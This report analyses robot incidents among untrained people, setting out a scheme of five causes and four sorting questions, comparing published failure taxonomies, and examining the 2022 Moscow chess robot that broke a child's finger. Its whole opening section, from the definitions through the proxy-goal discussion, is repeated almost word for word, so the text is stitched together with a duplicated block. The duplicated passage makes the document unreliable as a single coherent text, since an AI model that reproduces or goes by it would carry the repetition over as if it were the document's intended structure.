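# Documented incidents of home, service and entertainment robots harming people or property

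## What counts as a robot incident and how causes are told apart

Home, service and entertainment robots are machines that move under their own control among people who have no training in working with them. They vacuum floors, mow lawns, carry meals and parcels, patrol shopping centres, play board games and dance on stage. The standard definition of a robot, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) glossary *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), is a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". This means that it has motors and a program, and can do its task from what it senses without a person stepping in. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work, and ISO's examples range from cleaning and cooking to surveillance and carrying passengers. Robots that play chess or dance are not among those examples, but they belong in this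 report because they also move near untrained people.

The glossary classes a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. A later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), allows a mobile robot to be controlled remotely as well as control itself. That fits delivery robots that drive themselves until a remote operator (a person who watches or drives the machine from elsewhere) takes over.

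This report excludes factory robots because most of them work inside safety cages with trained operators. It excludes surgical robots because ISO treats medical robots as a separate class and they have their own incident records. The US Food and Drug Administration collected 10,624 reports on robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013 (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). The report also excludes road cars because official investigators already look into their crashes. *Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2020 paper that gives the surgical figure, argues that accidents with robots in everyday life should be investigated as rigorously as air crashes. It includes driverless cars among those robots, so its scope is wider than this report's.

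An incident is an event outside the laboratory in which a robot's action or inaction hurts someone, damages something or blocks someone's way. Incidents are a much narrower category than failures. In *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures* (2022), Honig, Bartal and colleagues read 10,072 Amazon reviews of robot vacuums, pool cleaners, grill cleaners and lawn mowers, and found failures reported in 4,549 of them. The most common complaints were unfinished work, breakdowns and chores left to the owner. Safety failures, the category nearest to incidents, were rare and mostly involved property damage or the risk of it.

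### From sensing to moving

A robot that responds to its surroundings works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and bumper switches take measurements. Software interprets these by building a representation of the world, such as a map or a set of obstacles, sometimes with a guess at where each obstacle is heading. A planner selects a movement that serves the robot's goal, and a controller converts it into motor commands. In a serving robot, one pass through the loop might start with a patch of pixels, which the software interprets as "forearm, 40 centimetres ahead, moving left". The planner then selects "wait", and the controller brakes the wheels.

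ISO's draft calls the position that a program specifies the "command pose" and the position that the robot reaches the "attained pose". A gap between the two suggests that the cause is in the machinery. The draft uses "sensory control" for motion that adjusts to readings from outward-facing sensors. Some or all of a robot's movements may lack this control. Such movement is scripted motion, which runs as programmed whatever is nearby.

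Safeguards are whatever keeps a wrong movement from hurting someone, and they can be placed anywhere around the control loop. A bumper switch can cut power to the wheels without waiting for the planner. A force limit caps how hard an arm can push. A springy joint gives way on contact without needing a sensor, which ISO calls passive compliance. Blade guards and barriers are separate from the software, and a stop button only helps if somebody can reach it. Winfield and colleagues explain that accident investigators often picture such safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in all the slices line up.

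A missing safeguard explains how a wrong movement reached someone's hand, but not why the arm moved. Published lists tend to mix safeguards with causes. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with factory robots and manipulators, summarised by Winfield and colleagues, lists inadequate safeguarding alongside inattentive operators and unexpected movements. Honig and colleagues use a single "safety" heading for design problems, which covers both a vacuum that fails to recognise stairs and a robot whose wheels keep turning after someone picks it up. The first is a sensing problem, while the second is a missing cut-off, which harms nobody until something else brings fingers near the wheels. Keeping safeguards in a separate column is also practical, because almost any injury from a machine implies that some guard was absent or too weak. If that counted as a cause, nearly every incident would be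 assigned to it.

### Five causes and four questions

Five causes cover most of what can go wrong in the loop:

- Hardware fault: a part fails to do what it was built to do. Sensors and batteries are parts, so a camera that sends black frames and a cell that catches fire both belong here.
- Misread situation: the hardware works and the robot senses its surroundings, but its software is wrong about what is there or what will happen next.
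- Misread goal: the robot acts on a wrong estimate of what a person wants, or is about to do on purpose.
- No sensing of the person or thing harmed: nothing in the robot could register it, or nothing that the robot registered could alter the movement. Scripted motion belongs here.
- Human error or interference: an operator, installer, remote driver or intruder causes the harmful action.

Four questions, asked in order, tell them apart. The first one that settles the matter ends the inquiry.

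1. Did the parts do what the software commanded? If not, the cause is a hardware fault.
2. Did a person command the harmful movement? If so, it is human error or interference.
3. Could the robot represent what it harmed? If not, it is a lack of sensing.
4. Would a correct reading have changed what the robot did? If so, the robot misread a situation or a goal.

A camera counts as working if it delivers the image it was built to deliver, even in a dim room where the software then makes an error. "Command" includes setting up a robot in a way that leads to harm, as well as steering it. Honig and colleagues describe vacuums that would not cross dark carpets because their software mistook the carpet for a drop. Some owners taped over the sensors, which meant the robots could fall down real stairs. The failure to cross the carpet counts as a misread situation, while the fall counts as human interference,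 with the misreading as an earlier cause.

A robot can "represent" whatever it is able to register, even if it failed to do so in a particular incident. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives the example of a white glue bottle that a robot misses because its camera image is overexposed. If the system can detect such bottles in a well-exposed image, it could represent this one, and the miss is a misreading.

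Now an invented example. A restaurant robot carries a bowl of soup to a table, and the soup ends up in a guest's lap.

If the software commanded a level tray but the log shows an eleven-degree tilt, and the cause was a worn gear that slipped, the incident is a hardware fault.

If instead the gear is sound, and a waiter steering the robot from a tablet drove it forward while the guest was still lifting the bowl, the cause is human error.

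Alternatively, nobody was steering the robot. Its only outward-facing sensor is a laser scanner at shin height, so it could not detect the arm it hit, which the guest had stretched across the aisle at the height of the tray.

Finally, the robot might have a camera at tray height. The camera picks up the arm, but the software labels it as the back of a chair and plans a path that just clears a chair, and then the arm moves. This is a misread situation, because with the right label the robot would have stopped, as it does for every guest it recognises.

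The remedies differ: a new gear, a lock on the tablet, another sensor, and better recognition software. A lid on the bowl would have protected the guest in every case, but the lack of one never caused the robot to move, so safeguards are a separate question from causes.

The answer to the last question can also be "no." If the camera detected the arm correctly but the robot was halfway through a scripted bow that nothing could interrupt, the cause is scripted motion, which is grouped with lack of sensing. The designer's choice of target is another possible reason for a "no," as discussed below.

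The order of the questions affects the count. A spill with both a worn gear and a wrong label counts as a hardware fault, because the inquiry stops at the worn gear. An incident counts as a misreading only when none of the other causes applies, so this method will probably undercount misreadings. That seems acceptable because misreading is the hardest of the five causes to prove, since proving it requires knowing what the software represented at the moment of the harm. The bias is harder to accept when it shifts blame onto people. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors that were only partly in their control, as could happen to a waiter with a laggy tablet.

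Investigators need records to answer these questions properly. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a counterpart to the aircraft flight recorder that stores a robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. An investigator could use such a log to compare the commanded tilt of the tray with its actual tilt, instead of depending on witnesses, video and the manufacturer's goodwill.

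Video is weaker evidence than it looks because it can fail to show that a robot was following the wrong plan, or that the plan came from a person controlling it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people clips of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. In one clip the arm binned a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of the viewers in that condition thought it had succeeded. A person was steering the arm by remote control in every clip, but the researchers did not mention this to the viewers.

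Honig and colleagues also could not confirm the source of a problem from a customer's review, so they assigned each failure to every category that might explain it. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, cites research in which even trained roboticists often could not see how a symptom related to its cause.

### Two things that "misread goal" can mean

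In another version of the soup example, the guest raises a palm to wave the robot away, but the software classifies the gesture as a request for the soup, and the robot moves the tray forward. The robot has located the hand correctly, but its estimate of what the guest wants is wrong, so this is a misread goal in the strict sense.

A robot can misread a goal only if its software estimates what the user wants. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) describes a robot that is asked "please bring me a drink" and has to work out whether the user means tea or soda from past habits, known preferences and what is available. If it brings the wrong one, it has misread a goal. However, this robot was part of a written scenario for an online study, not a product people could buy.

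People also use the phrase for a different problem, a poor proxy goal. A proxy goal is the measurable target that a designer gives a machine in place of what the owner wants. The owner of a vacuum wants a clean floor, but if the machine cannot measure cleanliness, the designer may use the amount of floor covered instead. A robot that covers the floor usually cleans it too. When it doesn't, the robot has done what its designer specified, but the owner is worse off. Honig and colleagues list "spreads dirt" among the complaints about vacuums. Their nearest category, a mismatch between what a robot is designed to do and what its user needs, mostly covers missing features, such as the ability to clean stairs, and includes little on badly chosen targets.

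A poor proxy can show up at the end of the four questions, when the robot registered everything correctly and could have acted otherwise, but carried on because its target gave no weight to the harm. None of the five causes fits that case, so the accurate entry is "proxy goal". Given the nature of these machines, I expect a poor proxy more often underlies another cause.

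## What counts as a robot incident and how causes are told apart

Home, service and entertainment robots are machines that move under their own control among people who have no training in working with them. They vacuum floors, mow lawns, carry meals and parcels, patrol shopping centres, play board games and dance on stage. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a glossary from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the standard definition of a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". This means that it has motors and a program, and can do its task from what it senses without a person stepping in. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at home or at work. The glossary's examples include cleaning, cooking, surveillance and carrying passengers. They don't include chess or dancing, but this report covers robots that do either because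 they also move near untrained people.

The glossary classes a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device" rather than a full robot. Under a later draft, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a mobile robot may have remote control as well as its own. That fits delivery robots that drive themselves until a remote operator (a person who watches or drives the machine from elsewhere) takes over.

This report excludes factory robots because most of them work inside safety cages with trained operators. It excludes surgical robots because ISO treats medical robots as a separate class and they have their own incident records. The US Food and Drug Administration collected 10,624 reports on robotic surgery between 2000 and 2013 (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). The report also excludes road cars because official crash investigators already look into them. *Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2020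 paper that gives the surgical figure, calls for accidents with everyday robots to be investigated as rigorously as air crashes. Its scope is wider than this report's because it counts driverless cars among those robots.

An incident is an event outside the laboratory in which a robot's action or inaction hurt someone, damaged something or blocked someone's way. This definition is much narrower than that of a failure. For *Using Online Customer Reviews to Classify, Predict, and Learn about Domestic Robot Failures*, Honig, Bartal and colleagues (2022) read 10,072 Amazon reviews of robot vacuums, pool cleaners, grill cleaners and lawn mowers, and found failures in 4,549 of them. The most common complaints were unfinished work, breakdowns and the effort the robot required from its owner. Safety failures, the category closest to incidents, were rare and mostly involved actual or potential property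 damage.

### From sensing to moving

A robot that responds to its surroundings works in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners and bumper switches take measurements. Software interprets them by turning them into a representation of the world, such as a map or a set of obstacles, sometimes with a guess at where each obstacle is heading. A planner picks a movement that serves the robot's goal, a controller converts the movement into motor commands, and the motors turn. For example, a serving robot's software might interpret a patch of pixels as a forearm 40 centimetres ahead, moving left. The planner would then choose to wait, and the controller would brake the wheels.

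The ISO draft calls the position that a program specifies the command pose, and the position that the robot actually reaches the attained pose. A gap between the two suggests that the cause lies in the machinery. The draft uses "sensory control" for motion that adjusts to what outward-facing sensors report. A robot may lack sensory control for some or all of its movements. Those movements are scripted motion, which runs as programmed whatever is nearby.

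Safeguards are anything that keeps a wrong movement from hurting someone, and they can act at different points in and around the loop. A bumper switch can cut power to the wheels without waiting for the planner. A force limit caps how hard an arm can push. A springy joint gives way on contact without needing a sensor. Blade guards and barriers don't depend on software, and a stop button only helps if somebody can reach it. Winfield and colleagues explain that accident investigators often picture these defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

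A missing safeguard explains how a wrong movement reached someone's hand, but not why the arm moved. Published lists tend to mix safeguards with causes. A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and manipulators, summarised by Winfield and colleagues, lists inadequate safeguarding alongside inattentive operators and unexpected movements. Honig and colleagues use a single "safety" heading for design problems, which includes both a vacuum that fails to recognise stairs and a robot whose wheels keep turning after someone picks it up. The vacuum has a sensing problem, while the other robot lacks a cut-off, which harms nobody until something else brings fingers near the wheels. Recording safeguards in a separate column is also practical, because almost any injury from a machine implies that some guard was absent or too weak, so inadequate safeguarding would be listed as the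 cause nearly every time.

### Five causes and four questions

Five causes cover most of what can go wrong in the loop:

- Hardware fault: a part fails to do what its maker built it to do. Sensors and batteries are parts, so a camera that sends black frames and a cell that catches fire both belong here.
- Misread situation: the hardware works and the robot senses its surroundings, but its software is wrong about what is there or what will happen next.
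- Misread goal: the robot acts on a wrong estimate of what a person wants, or is about to do on purpose.
- No sensing of the person or thing harmed: nothing in the robot could register it, or nothing that the robot registered could alter the movement. Scripted motion belongs here.
- Human error or interference: an operator, installer, remote driver or intruder causes the harmful action.

Four questions, in this order, tell them apart. The inquiry ends at the first one that yields a cause.

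1. Did the parts do what the software commanded? If not, the cause is a hardware fault.
2. Did a person command the harmful movement? If so, it is human error or interference.
3. Could the robot represent what it harmed? If not, it is a lack of sensing.
4. Would a correct reading have changed what the robot did? If so, the robot misread a situation or a goal.

A camera counts as working if it delivers the image its maker designed it to deliver, even in a dim room where the software then makes an error. "Command" includes setting a robot up in a way that leads to harm, as well as steering it. Honig and colleagues describe robot vacuums that would not cross dark carpets because their software mistook the carpets for a drop. Some owners taped over the sensors, and the robots could then fall down real stairs. Stopping at the carpet counts as a misread situation, while a fall counts as human interference,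 with the misreading as an earlier cause.

A robot can "represent" something if it is able to register it, even if it failed to do so during the incident. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives the example of a robot that misses a white glue bottle because its camera image is overexposed. If the system can detect such bottles in a good image, it could represent this one, and the miss is a misreading.

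Now an invented example. A restaurant robot carries a bowl of soup to a table, and the soup ends up in a guest's lap.

If the software commanded a level tray but a worn gear slipped and the log shows a tilt of eleven degrees, the cause is a hardware fault.

If instead the gear was sound and a waiter steering from a tablet drove the robot forward while the guest was still lifting the bowl, the cause is human error.

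In another version of the case, nobody was steering the robot. Its only outward-facing sensor is a laser scanner at shin height, and the guest had stretched an arm across the aisle at tray height. The scanner could not detect an arm at that height, so the robot hit it without sensing it.

In the final case, the robot has a camera at tray height, and the cause is a misread situation. The camera picks up a guest's arm, but the software labels it as the back of a chair and plans a path that just clears a chair. The arm then moves, and the robot hits it. With the right label, the robot would have stopped, as it does whenever it recognises a guest.

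The remedies differ widely: a new gear, a lock on the tablet, another sensor, or better recognition software. A lid on the bowl would have protected the guest in every case, but the lack of one never caused the robot to move.

The answer to the last question can also be "no". If the camera detected the arm correctly but the robot was halfway through a scripted bow that nothing could interrupt, the cause is scripted motion, which belongs in the same category as lack of sensing. The answer can also be "no" because of the target a designer chose, as discussed below.

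The order of the questions biases the result. A spill involving both a worn gear and a wrong label counts as a hardware fault, because the inquiry stops once it finds the worn gear. An incident counts as a misreading only when the other causes have been ruled out, so this method probably undercounts misreadings. That seems acceptable, because proving a misreading requires knowing what the software represented at the moment of the harm, which is very hard to establish. The bias seems less acceptable when it puts the blame on people. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors that were only partly in their control. A waiter with a laggy tablet could easily be blamed this way.

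Answering the questions properly requires records. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a counterpart to the aircraft flight recorder that stores a robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. An investigator could use such a log to compare the tray's commanded tilt with its actual tilt. Without one, the investigator depends on the manufacturer's goodwill, witnesses and video.

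Video is weaker evidence of what caused a robot incident than it may seem, because it can fail to show that the robot was following a wrong plan or that the plan came from a person controlling it. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people clips of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin. In one clip the arm binned a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of participants thought it had succeeded. A person was steering the arm by remote control in every clip, but the researchers did not tell the viewers.

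Honig and colleagues could not confirm the source of a problem from a customer's review either, so they assigned each failure to every category that might explain it. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, cites research in which the link between symptom and cause was often unclear even to trained roboticists.

### Two things that "misread goal" can mean

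In another version of the soup example, the guest raises a palm to wave the robot away, but the software classifies the gesture as a request for the soup and the robot extends the tray. This is a misread goal in the strict sense, because the robot located the hand correctly but was wrong about what the guest wanted.

A robot can misread a goal only if its software estimates what the user wants. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) describes a robot that is asked "please bring me a drink" and has to work out whether the user means tea or soda from past habits, known preferences and what is available. If it brings the wrong one, it has misread the user's goal. However, this robot existed only in a written scenario for an online study.

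People also use the phrase for a different problem, a poor proxy goal. A proxy goal is a measurable target that a designer gives a machine in place of what the owner wants. For example, the owner of a vacuum wants a clean floor, but if the machine cannot measure cleanliness, the designer might use the amount of floor it has covered instead. Covering more of the floor usually makes it cleaner. When it doesn't, the robot does what its designer specified and the owner is worse off; "spreads dirt" is among the complaints about vacuums that Honig and colleagues list. Their nearest category is a mismatch between a robot's design and its user's needs, but their examples are missing features, such as the ability to clean stairs, rather than badly chosen targets.

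At the end of the four questions, the explanation may turn out to be a poor proxy. The robot registered everything correctly and could have acted otherwise, but it carried on because its target gave no weight to the harm. None of the five causes fits that case, so the accurate entry is "proxy goal". A poor proxy can also contribute to an incident that has another cause. For example, a vacuum that cannot detect a mess, and whose target is to cover every square metre, has both problems. The proxy should then be noted beside the cause, as a missing safeguard is.

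The distinction matters because most consumer robots don't estimate anyone's intentions. A vacuum or mower starts on a schedule or at the press of a button and works through an area, with no estimate of its owner's wishes that could be wrong. When people say it misunderstood the owner, they are describing a misunderstanding by its designer. Some appliances may still misunderstand their users. Honig and colleagues report that the reviews contained every class of "social" failure in an earlier taxonomy, including misunderstanding the user. But those are customers' descriptions, and customers can feel misunderstood by a machine that doesn't estimate what they want.

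### How published schemes would sort the same cases

Researchers have sorted robot failures for two decades, often to help designers or to study trust, and their categories cut across the five causes.

One common vocabulary distinguishes faults, errors and failures. In Honig and Oron-Gilad's version, a fault is anything that puts the system into an error state, an error is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a failure is a degraded state of ability that makes the robot's behaviour deviate from the ideal, normal or correct. They give the example of a failure that follows from wrong face recognition in poor light. A worn gear and a dim room both count as faults under this definition, so it does not distinguish a hardware fault from a misreading of the surroundings. A robot can also hit a spectator in the face without entering any error state, if it is playing back a dance routine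 exactly as its programmer wrote it.

*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of robotic hospital carts, partly fills that gap. It distinguishes system-perspective errors from user-perspective errors, which can occur even when hardware and software work correctly. But it attributes user-perspective errors to mismatch, miscommunication or human misunderstanding, and these causes fit poorly when a machine hits a person it didn't sense.

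Honig and Oron-Gilad also built their own taxonomy. It separates technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise from uncertainties in dealing with the environment, other agents and people. Interaction failures therefore include both misread situations, such as a robot confused by a room, and human errors, such as an operator's slip on the controls. A misreading could equally count as a technical failure, since software failures include logic based on bad assumptions. Lee and colleagues, who took their scenarios from this taxonomy, classify the vague request for a drink as human error. A robot's wrong guess would then count as the user's mistake rather than as the robot misreading the goal.

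*A Taxonomy of Trust Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2020) divides failures into four types: design, system, expectation and user. In a design failure, the system behaves as intended but the design choice was poor. Scripted motion and poor proxy goals fit this type, but so do missing safeguards. Honig and colleagues tried to sort the customer reviews they studied into these types but gave up, because customers rarely reported enough to tell the types apart.

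Violette and colleagues classify robot errors as slips, lapses and mistakes, terms from the psychology of human error. In a slip the plan is right but the execution fails, in a lapse the robot loses the plan partway, and in a mistake the plan itself is wrong. The worn gear is a slip and the mislabelled arm is a mistake. The misread wave of the hand is also a mistake, so the scheme puts misread situations and misread goals in the same category. A robot that throws away a thermos, for example, may have taken it for a bottle or misunderstood what the person wanted thrown away. Scripted motion has no obvious place in the scheme, because the robot executes its programmer's plan flawlessly.

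Researchers still define these terms differently. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines errors as wrong actions caused by a lack of knowledge and mistakes as actions that turn out to be wrong, which matches neither scheme above. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) settles on "actions not as intended" and lets the people affected judge, so all the soup spills count as the same error under its definition.

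## The chess robot that broke a boy's finger in Moscow, 2022

On 19 July 2022 a robot arm broke the finger of a seven-year-old boy who was playing chess against it at the Moscow Open. Baza, a Russian news channel on Telegram, published a video two days later, and two chess officials spoke to Russian news agencies the same day. Almost all the press coverage relies on that video and their remarks.

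The robot was giving a simultaneous exhibition against three opponents on three boards. McGourty's *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* gives the most exact account of the position. The robot took a piece off d1, a square on White's back row, and the boy recaptured at once, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece there. *Russian Chess Robot Breaks Its Seven-Year-Old Opponent's Finger* (All That's Interesting, 2022) relays an NBC News description in which the boy set a rook on the square before the arm had fully withdrawn, and the arm then descended and caught him.

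The robot held the boy's finger for about 15 seconds. According to Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent* (2022), the robot's minders pushed buttons on a tablet to release him while a woman and three men worked the finger free and led him away. The finger was fractured. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, said the boy played the next day and finished the tournament in a cast, with volunteers writing down his moves.

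Sources disagree on the date of the injury. The AI Incident Database entry, *Chess-Playing Robot Broke Child's Finger in Russia*, lists 21 July, but one of the news reports it collects, from the Indian newspaper Mint, gives 19 July. The earlier date fits better because the tournament ran from 13 to 21 July (Bolding, 2022, *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger*), and a boy hurt on the last day could not have played in it the next day.

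### How the machine worked

FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022) called the manufacturer unclear, and the AI Incident Database lists the developer as unknown. McGourty names the designer as Konstantin Kosteniuk, father of the former women's world champion Alexandra Kosteniuk, and the machine's history supports this. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the robot had been playing people for 15 years, and The Moscow Times' *Dvorkovich, Chess Robot Go 1-1* reports that Kosteniuk, a former air force engineer, built his robotic arm in 2006. The article describes a 2010 demonstration at which the arm also played on three boards.

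The origin of the arm is less certain. BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old's finger during tournament in Russia* describes a standard industrial arm adapted for chess, but The Moscow Times reports that Kosteniuk built it himself.

The best description of the robot's sensing is from 2010, in New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match*. The robot grasped and released the pieces with three prongs. It detected moves through sensors in the pieces and a wired connection to the board, and had no camera or other optical device. After replying to its opponent's move, it pressed the chess clock to end its turn. There is no public information on whether the 2022 version worked the same way or had gained a camera.

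At the 2010 demonstration, somebody had put the robot's king and queen on each other's squares. Neither the robot nor its opponent, Kremlin adviser Arkady Dvorkovich, appeared to notice, and he soon captured the queen. The robot lost that game on time because it did not press its clock, and at one point it froze with a pawn in its grip.

Later that year the robot played the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Chess in Translation's *Kramnik and the robot* (2010) reports that it froze for a while after he put a pawn halfway between two squares. During a later pause he held out his hand to offer a draw, but the robot carried on playing, and McGourty writes that Kramnik had to pull his hand away very fast. New Atlas also describes a near miss, though a reader commenting under its article disputed that.

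Kosteniuk's robot beat a machine from the German manufacturer KUKA in a match on a Moscow boulevard (Mukhamedov, 2012, *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess*). It also gave an exhibition at the world rapid and blitz championships in 2018.

BusinessGhana said it was unclear what explanation, if any, the robot's makers had given for the injury. None of the news accounts draws on a log of the arm's commands or a technical inspection. Most describe the arm grabbing the boy's finger, but Digital Trends' *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger during game* describes it as apparently pinning the finger to the board.

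### Three explanations

Officials said that the boy moved too soon. Lazarev said that players must give the robot time to answer, "but the boy hurried, the robot grabbed him". Smagin said that the child had apparently broken "certain safety rules" and, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022), suggested that the boy did so while short of time on his clock.

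The video supports the first half of this, since it shows the boy reaching in before the robot had finished. His haste explains why his hand was on d1, but not why the arm came down on it or why the arm held on. His haste also does not count as human error under the four-question test, because all he did was move a rook.

Lazarev also blamed the operators, though translations of his remark differ. In most English versions, the operators "overlooked it", which sounds like a lapse in supervision. In *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022), they overlooked "some flaws", which sounds like a defect in the robot.

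Another explanation is that the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor who had read various accounts of the incident, said in Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?* (2022) that he thought the robot was going for a piece and got the hand instead. He said its programmers should have made it able to tell a thumb from a pawn. Smagin likewise said the robot was apparently trying to pick up another piece, according to Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy's Finger*.

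This explanation is hard to reconcile with the order of events. Nerdist inferred from the footage that the robot captures in two trips, first removing the opponent's piece from the board and then moving its own piece to the empty square. By McGourty's account, only the second trip remained. On that trip, the gripper would already be holding a piece to put down on d1, so it wouldn't need to grasp anything there. The explanation would fit better if the gripper came down empty, perhaps because the software had already registered the rook and started a new capture. The written accounts don't mention whether the gripper was holding a piece.

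Even if the gripper was empty, that would not show that the robot mistook the boy's finger for a chess piece. A robot like the one New Atlas described closes its prongs where a piece should be and squeezes whatever is there. To tell a finger from a piece, it would need a sensor that gives different readings for the two, and the 2010 robot had no such sensor.

The remaining explanation is that the arm completed its move with no means of detecting a hand. BusinessGhana gives this explanation, comparing the arm to factory robots that follow set paths and often cannot sense people nearby. It accounts for each step in the video. On this account, the arm cleared d1, moved away, and came back because the capture was only half done. The finger was in the way, and the arm stayed where it was because its program had no response to a trapped hand. FOX 9 observed no severe twisting or other movement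 after the grip, which is consistent with an arm holding its position. Kramnik's near miss also supports this explanation, because the robot kept playing then too after a hand entered its space.

The pawn that Kramnik left between two squares shows that an odd reading from the board could stop the arm. In 2022, however, the arm kept going after the boy's rook landed on the square it was heading for. The software may not have checked the board again during its move, or the board may have registered the rook and the software handled the reading badly. Bolding allows for both explanations, writing that the robot was either "not finished moving, or misreading the situation". In either case, sensors inside chess pieces would not have registered a finger. If the 2022 machine still worked as it did in 2010, the cause is a lack of sensing, as it is with the scripted motion of dancing robots.

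A fault is harder to rule out. The Russian grandmaster Sergey Karjakin blamed "some kind of software error or something", and broken parts can also make robot arms dangerous. Hackaday's *Demonstrate Danger Safely* (2022) retells a colleague's story of an arm that went out of control and almost hit him because of a broken encoder wheel, a part that measures how far a joint has turned. The Moscow arm went to the correct square, so a positioning fault is unlikely, but the gripper could still have jammed.

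### Waiting as a safety rule

Telling players to wait is a way to keep their hands away from the arm without a sensor. This works only if no one has a hand over the board while the arm is moving there. If the software never checks for this, the only protection is that players wait. The robot also relied on people in 2010, though harmlessly, when it played as if they had set up the board correctly and lost a queen because the king and queen were misplaced.

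The end of the robot's turn was easiest to misjudge during a capture. A human player captures in one quick action, taking one piece off the square and putting another on it. The robot does this in two trips. Between them, the square is empty and the arm is moving away, which looks like the end of a turn to someone used to human opponents. The arm was also playing on two other boards, so a player could easily have thought it was moving on to the next one.

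A strong young player may be more likely to make this mistake than a weak one. Baza described the boy as one of Moscow's 30 best players under nine. Recapturing is often the most obvious move, and a player who expects the exchange has his reply ready before the robot finishes its move. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher interviewed in *Why did this chess-playing robot break a child's finger?* (Smith, 2022), said that the child tried to reply faster than the program expected. If he was also short of time, as Smagin suggested, the safety rule required him to wait when he needed to move quickly, which is hard for a seven-year-old in the middle of a game. Kramnik, an adult with decades of tournament experience, also thought the robot had finished when it had only paused.

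It is also unclear whether the boy knew the rule. Lazarev maintained that the children had received safety instructions and knew to wait, according to Information Age. But Smagin said that the boy "did not realise he first had to wait", and All That's Interesting quotes him as adding, "Apparently, children need to be warned." The instruction was too weak to protect the boy if he heard it, and blaming him for breaking it makes little sense if he didn't.

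Smagin called the robot "absolutely safe" and the injury a coincidence, the first he could recall. A long run without injuries is some evidence of safety, and it includes a 2010 game against another seven-year-old, Arina Shtypel, who said afterwards that she hadn't been afraid. But an injury count leaves out near misses. Kramnik's, twelve years earlier, showed what would happen when somebody reached in at the wrong moment, but it wasn't counted because he moved his hand away in time.

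### What would have stopped the arm

The usual precautions for industrial arms keep people out of reach. Many factories use cages with interlocked doors. The Hackaday writer's team drew a line on the floor at the arm's maximum radius and stayed outside it whenever the power was on. A chess opponent has to sit within reach, so a chess robot needs safeguards that work at close range.

A force limit would have let the robot touch the boy but not press or squeeze hard enough to break a bone. Chess pieces are light, so moving them takes very little force. Accounts conflict on whether the gripper squeezed his finger or the arm pinned it to the board, so only a limit on both parts would certainly have helped.

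A light curtain is a row of beams that stops a machine when something breaks them. One along the player's side of each board, active only while the arm was working there, would have tripped as the boy reached in. If NBC's description is right, his rook was on the square before the arm descended, so the arm should have had time to stop, and his early move would have caused only a short delay. In an online discussion titled *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during chess tournament*, an anonymous commenter listed light curtains, emergency stop buttons and controls that need both hands among the protections that industry requires and this robot appeared to lack. Two-handed controls would also work at a chessboard, because a player holding down two buttons to make the arm move cannot reach for a rook.

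BusinessGhana suggests a camera above the board that disables the arm when a foreign object enters the picture. This is less demanding than the recognition Calo had in mind, because the software would only need to detect something that was neither a chess piece nor part of the robot, without identifying it as a hand. It would therefore have fewer ways to be wrong.

A simpler fix might have prevented this injury. If the sensors still reported each piece's position, the software could have checked whether d1 was empty before lowering the arm, and stopped when it found the rook. This check would not have protected Kramnik, because his outstretched hand held no piece.

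A quick release might not have prevented the fracture, which may have happened at first contact, but it would have spared the boy most of the 15 seconds that followed. Maria O'Sullivan, a law academic at Monash University, told Information Age that even ordinary machinery has mechanisms that detect a problem and shut it down, and called it worrying that this robot did not appear to have one.

### Who took the blame

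Commentators outside Russia mostly rejected the officials' version. McGourty wrote that they "didn't cover themselves in glory" by blaming the young player. BusinessGhana turned Smagin's phrase around, saying the designers had violated safety rules by building a machine that could hurt people inadvertently. Walsh blamed the people who built the robot and those who switched it on at the tournament. Know Your Meme's *Chess Robot Breaks Boy's Finger* complained in its headline that the robot's "masters" claimed it was the boy's fault. Blaming the boy went further than the "moral crumple zones" of human operators, because it put part of the blame on a child who had no control over the machine.

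Lazarev also said that his federation had rented the robot and had "nothing to do with" it, and that the operators would have to think about strengthening its protection. His account leaves out the organisers' own part in the incident, since they chose to seat young children in front of the arm.

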